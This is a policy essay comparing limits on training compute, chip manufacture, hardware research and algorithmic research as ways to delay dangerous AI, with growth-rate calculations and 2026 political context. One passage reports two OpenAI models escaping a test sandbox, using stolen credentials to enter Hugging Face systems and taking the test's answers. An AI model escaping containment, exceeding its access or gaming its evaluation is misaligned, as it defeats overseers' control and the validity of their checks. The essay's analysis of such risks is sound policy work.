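# Which AI inputs to regulate for near-term risk reduction: compute, hardware or algorithms

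## The inputs to an advanced AI model and what a government can restrict

Developers build their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from computing power (compute), algorithms and data. A government that wants to lower the risks from such systems can limit these inputs, much as governments already limit trade in nuclear materials and in the chemicals used to make nerve gas. It can cap the largest computations, limit the manufacture of AI chips, or restrict research on better chips or better algorithms. These measures differ in how soon they take effect, how well a government can enforce them and what they cost. People who agree that AI development should slow down often disagree about which measures to use, and others want none of them. The dispute became practical in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace and President Donald Trump refused.

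### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developing one requires chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia and a few other firms design these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Cloud companies and AI developers install the chips in data centres and connect thousands of them to work on a single problem. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a cluster of 20,000 chips that draws more than 25 megawatts, and companies have since built far larger ones. The compute stock is the combined computing power of all the AI chips in existence at a given time.

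The developer reserves part of that stock for a training run, the computation that produces the model. A model of this kind is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers. During the run the chips feed it text and other data, compare its predictions with the real continuation, and adjust the numbers to shrink the error, over and over for weeks or months. Engineers measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total over the run is the training compute. Estimating it takes only multiplication. Suppose that 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the run keeps them working at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

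20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(The speed, the 40 percent and the 100 days are round numbers for illustration.) Developers then refine the model, for instance by letting it practise tasks and rewarding good results. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues put the cost of this stage well below that of the main run, but developers have since used much more computing for it.

Algorithms and data determine how much capability each operation yields. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Particular skills can still appear abruptly. A better algorithm or a cleaner dataset lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and by convention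 it includes gains from better data and training methods. To compare runs from different years, analysts multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year and call the product effective compute. If methods have become four times as efficient since the base year, the run above counts as about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

Once the model exists, running it to get answers or actions is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but popular products serve many millions of people. Sastry and colleagues collected company estimates, most of them from around 2019 to 2021, that put inference at between 60 and 90 percent of AI computing. The split may have changed since then, but the estimates still matter for choosing what to restrict, because a rule that makes chips scarce affects everyone who uses AI, while a rule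 about training runs affects a few companies.

### Four things a rule can act on

Leaving aside idle time, the effective compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the length of the run, times the efficiency of the algorithms. A regulator can target any of these factors.

A training limit restricts how the compute stock is used. It is a legal ceiling on the size, growth or share of computing devoted to training frontier models, and a pause sets that ceiling at the present level. The chips stay in place and continue to run models for users. Factories also keep making new chips, so the capacity for a much larger training run accumulates while the limit lasts. This unused room for progress is usually called overhang, and the worry is that developers will use it all at once when the limit ends.

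A limit on chip manufacture restricts the supply of new chips but does not affect existing ones, so it takes effect gradually. It also restricts inference along with training, unless the rule separates training-capable chips, which can efficiently train a new frontier model, from inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

Restrictions on hardware research affect how fast chips improve, which is usually measured by performance per dollar, the operations per second that a dollar of chips provides. A new chip design takes years to get from the laboratory to the data centre, so these restrictions take effect slowly. They also affect the smaller source of growth in training runs. Sastry and colleagues point out that in the decade or so before 2024, developers scaled up their training runs mainly by buying more chips, and only secondarily by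 buying better ones.

Restrictions on algorithmic research affect how efficiently developers can train models. A government might forbid certain experiments or the publication of certain methods. It would then be regulating an idea or a few pages of code.

The four factors are less independent than multiplying them suggests. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress. Better algorithms also make a limit on compute less effective. Under a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a developer legally train a model that would previously have required 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

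Data and researchers are inputs too, but few proposals make them the main target. Much training data comes from countless sources on the public internet and is easy to copy. Restricting researchers would mean limiting where they may work and with whom they may share ideas. Sastry and colleagues think civil liberties rightly prevent this, except in narrow areas such as visas and education funding. A regulator would also struggle to measure talent, since citation counts are a poor guide to who will have the next important idea.

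### Why compute is easier to govern than algorithms

Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes made the fullest case for starting with compute in a 2024 paper. They base it on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs an industrial building, heavy cooling, a power connection and permits. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two customers cannot use the same chip at once. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. It also comes from very few firms. At the time of writing, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips ordered by outside customers,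 and ASML had no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, which has reduced Nvidia's dominance, but TSMC makes those chips too.

An algorithm has almost none of these properties. Once someone has posted a paper, anyone can copy it for free, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Companies can keep their methods secret for a while, but employees take them to new jobs and hackers steal them. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs as follows, based on judgement rather than measurement.

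| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Made by few firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The paper describes several weaknesses of compute controls. Satellites can locate a data centre but cannot show what its machines are computing, and most large sites also do ordinary work unrelated to AI. Developers might learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites. Some dangerous models need little compute, which is why a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for others. Controls also give an excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry.

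A more basic limit of the argument is that it concerns what a government could enforce, and an input that is easy to control may not be the best one to control. The authors disagree about which compute policies would be desirable. The link between compute and risk rests on evidence from scaling laws that the most capable general models take the most computing to train. That evidence is strong for the frontier at any given moment, but weaker as a basis for a fixed compute ceiling over many years, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Governments are also less able to control algorithms than any other input.

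Most safety law deals with finished products, but Sastry and colleagues argue that for frontier models a rule on sale or use comes too late. A copy of a finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training took, thieves can steal it, and it can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. An incident in July 2026 closely fits the last possibility. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an isolated test environment. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and take the answers to the test that OpenAI was running on them. A law about products on the market would not have covered the unreleased system, and a limit on training would have helped only if it had taken effect before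 that system existed.

### Which risks, and what delay can do about them

Near-term risk reduction means lowering the chance of catastrophe within a few years. Discussion centers mostly on three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. The second is automated AI research, often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so that capabilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or correct them. The third is misuse, such as using a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

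Restrictions on inputs reduce some of these dangers more than others. A training limit holds back new, more capable models, which are the source of most concern about loss of control, but it does little about misuse of a model that anyone can already download. It only partly addresses automated research, because a company could comply with the limit and still run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers. Running those copies is inference, which only a rule on chips or on research itself would restrict directly.

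All of these restrictions work by delaying dangerous models. If a limit moves the arrival of a dangerous model from 2028 to 2031 and nobody uses the interval, the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 falls, but the chance of one eventually stays the same. To lower the eventual risk, people have to use the time to develop better methods of training and inspecting models, stronger security, laws, and defences against attack. The restricted activity must also not simply move to places or actors that the restriction does not cover. Such movement, called leakage, can leave the world worse off if those actors are less careful.

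A hypothetical example shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if careful developers build it now, 6 percent if they first get a year to prepare, and 15 percent if a careless rival builds it first because the limit held the careful developers back. If p is the probability of that displacement, the risk under the limit is 6(1 − p) + 15p percent, which is below 10 percent only while p is less than about 44 percent. If the careful developers waste the year, their risk stays at 10 percent and any chance of displacement makes the limit harmful. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of slowing AI is about these quantities. This disagreement also explains why both sides emphasize verification, which means checking that others are keeping to a restriction, using evidence a distrustful party would accept.

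Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and secure their models, and that the industry should slow down enough to do this properly. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because a pause would forgo benefits.

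### The argument in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Nolan, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked Washington to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main worry was that automated research could speed up progress too much, in which case society might need the option to "buy time".

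The statement can fairly be read as a request for a way to slow AI development, with the decision to use it left for later. The signatories did not call for a pause or ask any company to slow down immediately. Business Standard noted that they did not specify the tools, so the statement does not support limiting compute over limiting chips or algorithms. Some signatories warned against a system that would favour a few large companies over smaller competitors.

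They said they turned to government because a company that slows alone expects its rivals to pass it. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, rejects this. On 12 September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Sacks replied that these people set the pace themselves and could stop whenever they liked (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also said the call smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer ones.

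Events since then partly support each side. OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models to work on safety and security, but said that it lost ground by doing so and could not tell whether other laboratories held to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. Companies can therefore slow down alone, but it is unclear whether any would do so for a year.

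Trump has opposed a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said some guardrails were possible but named none. According to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he wrote in a later post that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that China would gain most from an American slowdown. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" about AI and called for open and inclusive development.

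In practice, the administration has been less hands-off than this suggests. By Nolan's account, export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks in the early summer of 2026, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged its capabilities. At the end of September, Trump and company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers as internal company controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee. These layers concern how a company checks its models and do not limit any input.

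Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Democrats will have a new chance to legislate when they take over Congress in January 2027, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that this will be difficult because the legislature is slow and the president prefers "self-policing" by the industry.

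## Estimating how much time each restriction buys

To choose among these restrictions, a regulator needs to know roughly how long each would delay a dangerous model. A rough estimate requires a logarithm and the growth rates of training compute, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers know the first two rates fairly well, but their estimates of the third range from less than 2 times to 60 times a year. The choice between limiting training and limiting algorithmic research depends largely on that third rate.

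### The calculation

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the yearly growth factors multiply as well:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × algorithmic progress

The training compute of a run is the money a developer spends on it times the operations that each dollar buys. Hence:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

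The most current values come from *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the growth in compute.

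Now suppose that danger begins at 100 times the effective compute of today's largest run. Nobody knows where the true level is, and 100 is only an example. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches that level after t years, where

t = ln 100 ÷ ln g

The standard estimate has long been that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, with no restriction, g is 5 × 3 = 15 and the danger level is 1.7 years away. If a government freezes training compute at its present level, only algorithms keep improving, so g falls to 3 and the wait becomes 4.2 years. If it freezes algorithms instead, g is 5 and the wait is 2.9 years. If performance per dollar stops improving completely, spending can still grow. Training compute then grows by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year, so g is about 10 and the wait is 2.0 years. The last column repeats the calculation for tenfold algorithmic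 progress a year.

| Restriction | Wait if algorithms improve threefold a year | Wait if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Training compute frozen | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Algorithms frozen | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Performance per dollar frozen | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, freezing training compute buys two and a half years and freezing algorithms buys 14 months. If they improve tenfold a year, freezing training compute buys only 10 months and freezing algorithms buys 20. The ranking flips because the input that isn't frozen keeps growing at its own rate, so it is better to freeze whichever grows faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the two freezes buy equal time when algorithms also improve fivefold a year. Freezing hardware research buys the least time in both cases, because hardware performance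 per dollar grows more slowly than anything else in the calculation.

The ranking does not depend on the guess about how much compute is dangerous. If danger begins at 1,000 times today's effective compute, every wait in the table is 50% longer, and if it begins at 10 times, every wait is half as long. The table does not include a halt to chip manufacture, which affects the stock of compute first and training runs only after a delay.

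### How firm the compute and hardware figures are

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 each year. Across that range, the wait under an algorithm freeze varies only from 3.3 to 2.6 years. The largest run in its records is xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would put the example's danger level at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the same methods. Developers often keep these numbers secret, so larger runs may exist.

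A bigger doubt is whether growth of 5 times a year can continue. The chips sold each quarter now add about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year. Training runs have grown faster than total capacity partly because the leading companies have bought a rising share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading companies may hold so much of the total within a few years that their growth will depend on how fast factories make chips.

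Training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the total scale-up since 2018 to this. (In the identity above, run length is part of spending, because using a chip for longer costs more.) Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and if the trend continues, frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027.

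Suppose growth in training compute slows to 2.5 times a year while algorithms improve threefold. With no restriction, the danger level is 2.3 years away. A training freeze still delays it to 4.2 years, but an algorithm freeze now delays it to 5.0. The ranking can therefore flip even if algorithms improve no faster than the older estimates suggest.

The hardware figure is the least important of the three. Epoch AI calculated it by adding up the rated performance of 24 kinds of AI chip sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, then dividing by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. The range is 36 to 66 percent a year. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Even if it kept doubling every year, a freeze on hardware research would buy about seven months instead of three and a half, assuming threefold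 algorithmic progress.

### Estimates from the record of past models

The rate of algorithmic progress is far less certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter article reviewing the evidence, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. He adds that this guess might change from day to day. A training freeze would hold off the danger level in the example for 6.6 years if the rate is 2 times a year, but for only 1.2 years if it is 50.

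The standard estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and other Epoch AI researchers. They fitted a statistical model to the size, training data and date of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The fit wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Ho now reports a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for this estimate, and calls one critique of the assumption potentially devastating. The paper also covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later refinement that has produced many recent gains, so it is best read as a record of past progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range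 of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the estimate closer to the present. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons hard. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

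where k is the payoff from more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k they needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average k was 0.168. With k in hand they could work out b for every model, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

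e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The least reliable input is the value of k. Taken separately, the three families give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. At the central value of 6, compute and algorithms have contributed about equally to progress, and the two freezes lead to similar waits, 2.6 years under a training freeze and 2.9 years under an algorithm freeze.

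Another widely quoted figure, also about 3 times a year, measures the efficiency of inference, not training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run models on standard tests from April 2024 to late 2025. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3. This figure matters for how many copies of a model a company can afford to run, but it does not belong in a calculation about training runs, and its agreement with the 2024 training estimate is probably a coincidence.

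### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

The highest estimates are of how quickly the training compute that other developers need to reproduce an existing capability falls. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell.

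The median estimate across levels was 16× per year for 2023 to 2025, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60×. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000× per year, and each line was fitted to at most eight models. Taking other studies into account, Scher forecast 20× for the coming year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, replied that such a spread showed that the method was unreliable. He argued that developers tune newer models to do well on tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Newer models also do more of their reasoning when used, which shifts some compute from training to inference. He at first blamed the result on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, but withdrew that objection after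 Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16 again and a weighted average of 44. Shah still accepted that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catching up. His own forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13 times in a year, although he expected this to overstate the underlying progress.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers know that the goal is reachable and often have some idea how the leader reached it. They can also use the leader's model to generate training data for a smaller one, which is called distillation. Ho mentions an early case in which a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it requires a stronger model and so does little to extend the frontier. Progress at the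 frontier is also harder to measure. Measuring it requires estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model, and usually nobody has trained a model with those methods at that scale.

A regulator needs both rates. The arrival of the first dangerous model depends on the rate of progress at the frontier, and the catch-up rate determines how long a ceiling on training compute keeps a known capability from smaller developers. After a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with threefold progress, 6 × 10²⁴ at Scher's median rate and under 2 × 10²⁴ at his higher rate of 60-fold. Using the 60-fold rate in the first table would be a mistake because under a training freeze nobody would have a more capable model to distil.

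*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year and concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to limit some research too. In the example here, a training freeze buys less than four months at 60 times a year, but two and a half years at 3 times. So Barnett's conclusion holds only if the rate is near the top of the range or the danger level is much closer than 100 times today's effective compute.

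### Experiments give lower numbers

All of these estimates are based on models that companies released, where better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together. Researchers can separate the two by retraining old and new designs under controlled conditions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and estimated algorithmic gains of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. That implies a total gain of 3,360 times, compared with 22,000 times in the 2024 Epoch AI paper's implied estimate.

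Two changes account for 88 percent of the estimated total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was the discovery in 2022 that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models. Both changes help more as training runs grow. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other improvements tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, and their effect did not depend much on scale.

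The historical rate of algorithmic progress depends partly on how fast training runs grew. If a developer had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then invented nothing, its measured advantage over LSTMs would still have risen every year as its training runs grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a modern type of Transformer trained on ever more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress would stop under a training freeze. They also find that for a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold.

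The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from experiments using less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP to training runs more than 10,000 times larger. Frontier runs are larger than those by a similar factor. The study also leaves out reasoning models and all other developments since 2023.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) checked the result against a public contest. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a fixed accuracy on a fixed dataset, using eight chips. Comparing the winning entries with the 2019 starting point gives progress of 1.6 times a year. Nearly all of the gain since 2024 came from doing fewer operations rather than making the chips work faster. Some of the winning tricks work only at that model size or only for that contest, which would make 1.6 too high, but the contest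 also forbids better data and larger models, which would make the figure too low. Adding a rough allowance for data raises the estimate to about 2.2.

### Better algorithms or better data

Ho's best guess is that training methods become 10 times more efficient each year, but he doubts that new algorithms could explain so large a gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At that rate, training methods would have become about a million times more efficient between them, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks most of the gain came from data, an argument he credits to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers once trained on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite their data, generate more of it with other models, and pay specialists to write examples, at a cost of billions of dollars. Ho is not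 sure that better data is enough to explain the gain, because some studies exclude distilled models and still find fast progress. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms themselves were starting to matter more, notably in training by trial and error.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times. Together, the newest data and recipe improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn against dismissing work on model design, which has mainly made much larger runs possible, and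 they think careful filtering may matter less for large models. Gundlach cautions that the original GPT-2 went through a small dataset many times, so part of the apparent gain from data comes from using more of it rather than from its quality.

Steven Byrnes is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Apart from the Transformer, he puts improvements to the core learning algorithm at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, though he notes that he has never trained a language model. He checks this estimate against nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent. He splits the 600-fold saving into roughly 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 times from better algorithms, 2.5 times from tuning the software to the chips and 8 times from better data. He also warns that some gains may be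 counted twice. When engineers rewrite software to exploit a new chip, a company may record the gain as algorithmic progress while an outside analyst records it as better hardware. Multiplying the two rates, as the calculation above does, would then exaggerate total growth.

The split between data and algorithms matters for drafting, because a rule against research on algorithms may not cover people who collect and clean data. In the first table, "algorithms frozen" means that both kinds of work stop. Suppose instead that data provides two thirds of threefold progress on a logarithmic scale, roughly the share in Patel and Han's experiment, and that the rule stops only the rest. The danger level is then 2.0 years away, compared with 2.9 under a complete freeze, so the rule delays it by about three months instead of 14.

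The choice of estimate has a much larger effect on the value of a training freeze. The next table leaves out the estimates for inference and for catching up.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Wait under a training freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and recipes | 1.57 | 10 years |
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 10 years |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Pre-training, with compute growing | 2.1 | 6.2 years |
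| Epoch AI's 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier scores on many tests | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Ho | All training, best guess | 10 | 2.0 years |

The two lowest estimates most closely reflect what a training freeze would do, since they compare old and new methods at one small scale. But their training runs used millions of times less compute than frontier runs and left out most of the recent methods. The two highest estimates include more of those methods but also count gains that came from larger runs. A regulator should probably plan for a rate between 2 and 10, a range that doesn't settle whether a training freeze or an algorithm freeze buys more time.

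### What the calculation leaves out

Evidence on scale suggests that freezing one input affects the others, but the calculation treats them as independent. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research group Forethought argues that a firm cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than the usual estimates imply, because it would also stop part of algorithmic progress. Restrictions on algorithmic research would be less effective if training runs kept growing, since larger runs make good ideas more valuable and easier to notice. These effects favour freezing compute, but nobody has measured them at the scale of a frontier model.

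It also treats capability as a function of effective compute alone. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much on some tests as they would have with 10 times more training compute. Part of this gain came from using more inference compute, which a limit on training does not restrict. Models with the same overall score can also differ in particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A danger level stated in effective compute is therefore only a rough guide to when a model could, say, design a pathogen.

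The most serious omission may be that AI systems now help with the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Neither figure directly measures how much faster algorithms are improving.

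Automated researchers could improve themselves at an accelerating rate if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Published estimates differ on whether it does. Ho thinks the need for ever larger training runs will probably prevent the most extreme outcomes, and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has argued that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers could also slow their progress.

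Even a modest acceleration in algorithmic progress changes the comparison. Suppose algorithms improve threefold in the first year, sixfold in the second and twelvefold in the third. With no restriction, the danger level is 1.6 years away. A training freeze delays it by about 14 months, to 2.7 years, instead of by two and a half years. An algorithm freeze delays it by about 16 months, assuming the freeze also stops AI systems from doing the research. To enforce that, a government would have to control how companies use the models they already have.

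## Writing a limit on large training runs

The estimates above assume that a government can simply freeze training compute, but someone has to draft the rule first. The drafter must choose what to limit and at what level, decide what happens when a developer wants to exceed that level, and provide for changing it as methods improve. Choosing what to limit is the hardest part. Existing laws use total training compute. In 2026, researchers and AI companies proposed three other bases: how a company allocates its compute, how well a model predicts text, and how capable or risky the model proves to be.

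### Total training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. None of these rules limits how much compute a developer may use for training, as long as it meets the duties.

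*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same unit for an outright ban. Under this draft, written for MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids the largest runs and supervises smaller ones. People could keep using existing models.

| Rule | Training compute above | Consequence |
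|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment and other duties |
| MIRI draft, Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft, Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |

The ban would therefore start at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would have prohibited both.

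A developer can calculate a training run's total compute before it begins, so a ceiling can prevent a model from being built. The difficulty is deciding which compute to count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to get around a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use unusually large amounts of compute on inference.

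A drafter can deal with the first three by adding up all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors. SB 53 partly does this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by practice and reward). But if a ban used the full count, a small firm that spent a few hundred dollars adapting a free model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would break the law, because the original 10²⁵ would count towards its total. Distillation is even harder to cover. If the rule ignores the compute that went into the stronger model, a developer can copy much of that model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. If the rule includes it, the drafter has to specify how much of it to count when a chatbot wrote only some of the pages in a dataset.

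No method of counting training compute includes the compute used for inference, yet more inference can reduce the training a capability requires. In Ansari's illustrative example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers straight away, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one imposed any duty on inference.

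The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known general critique of compute thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training.

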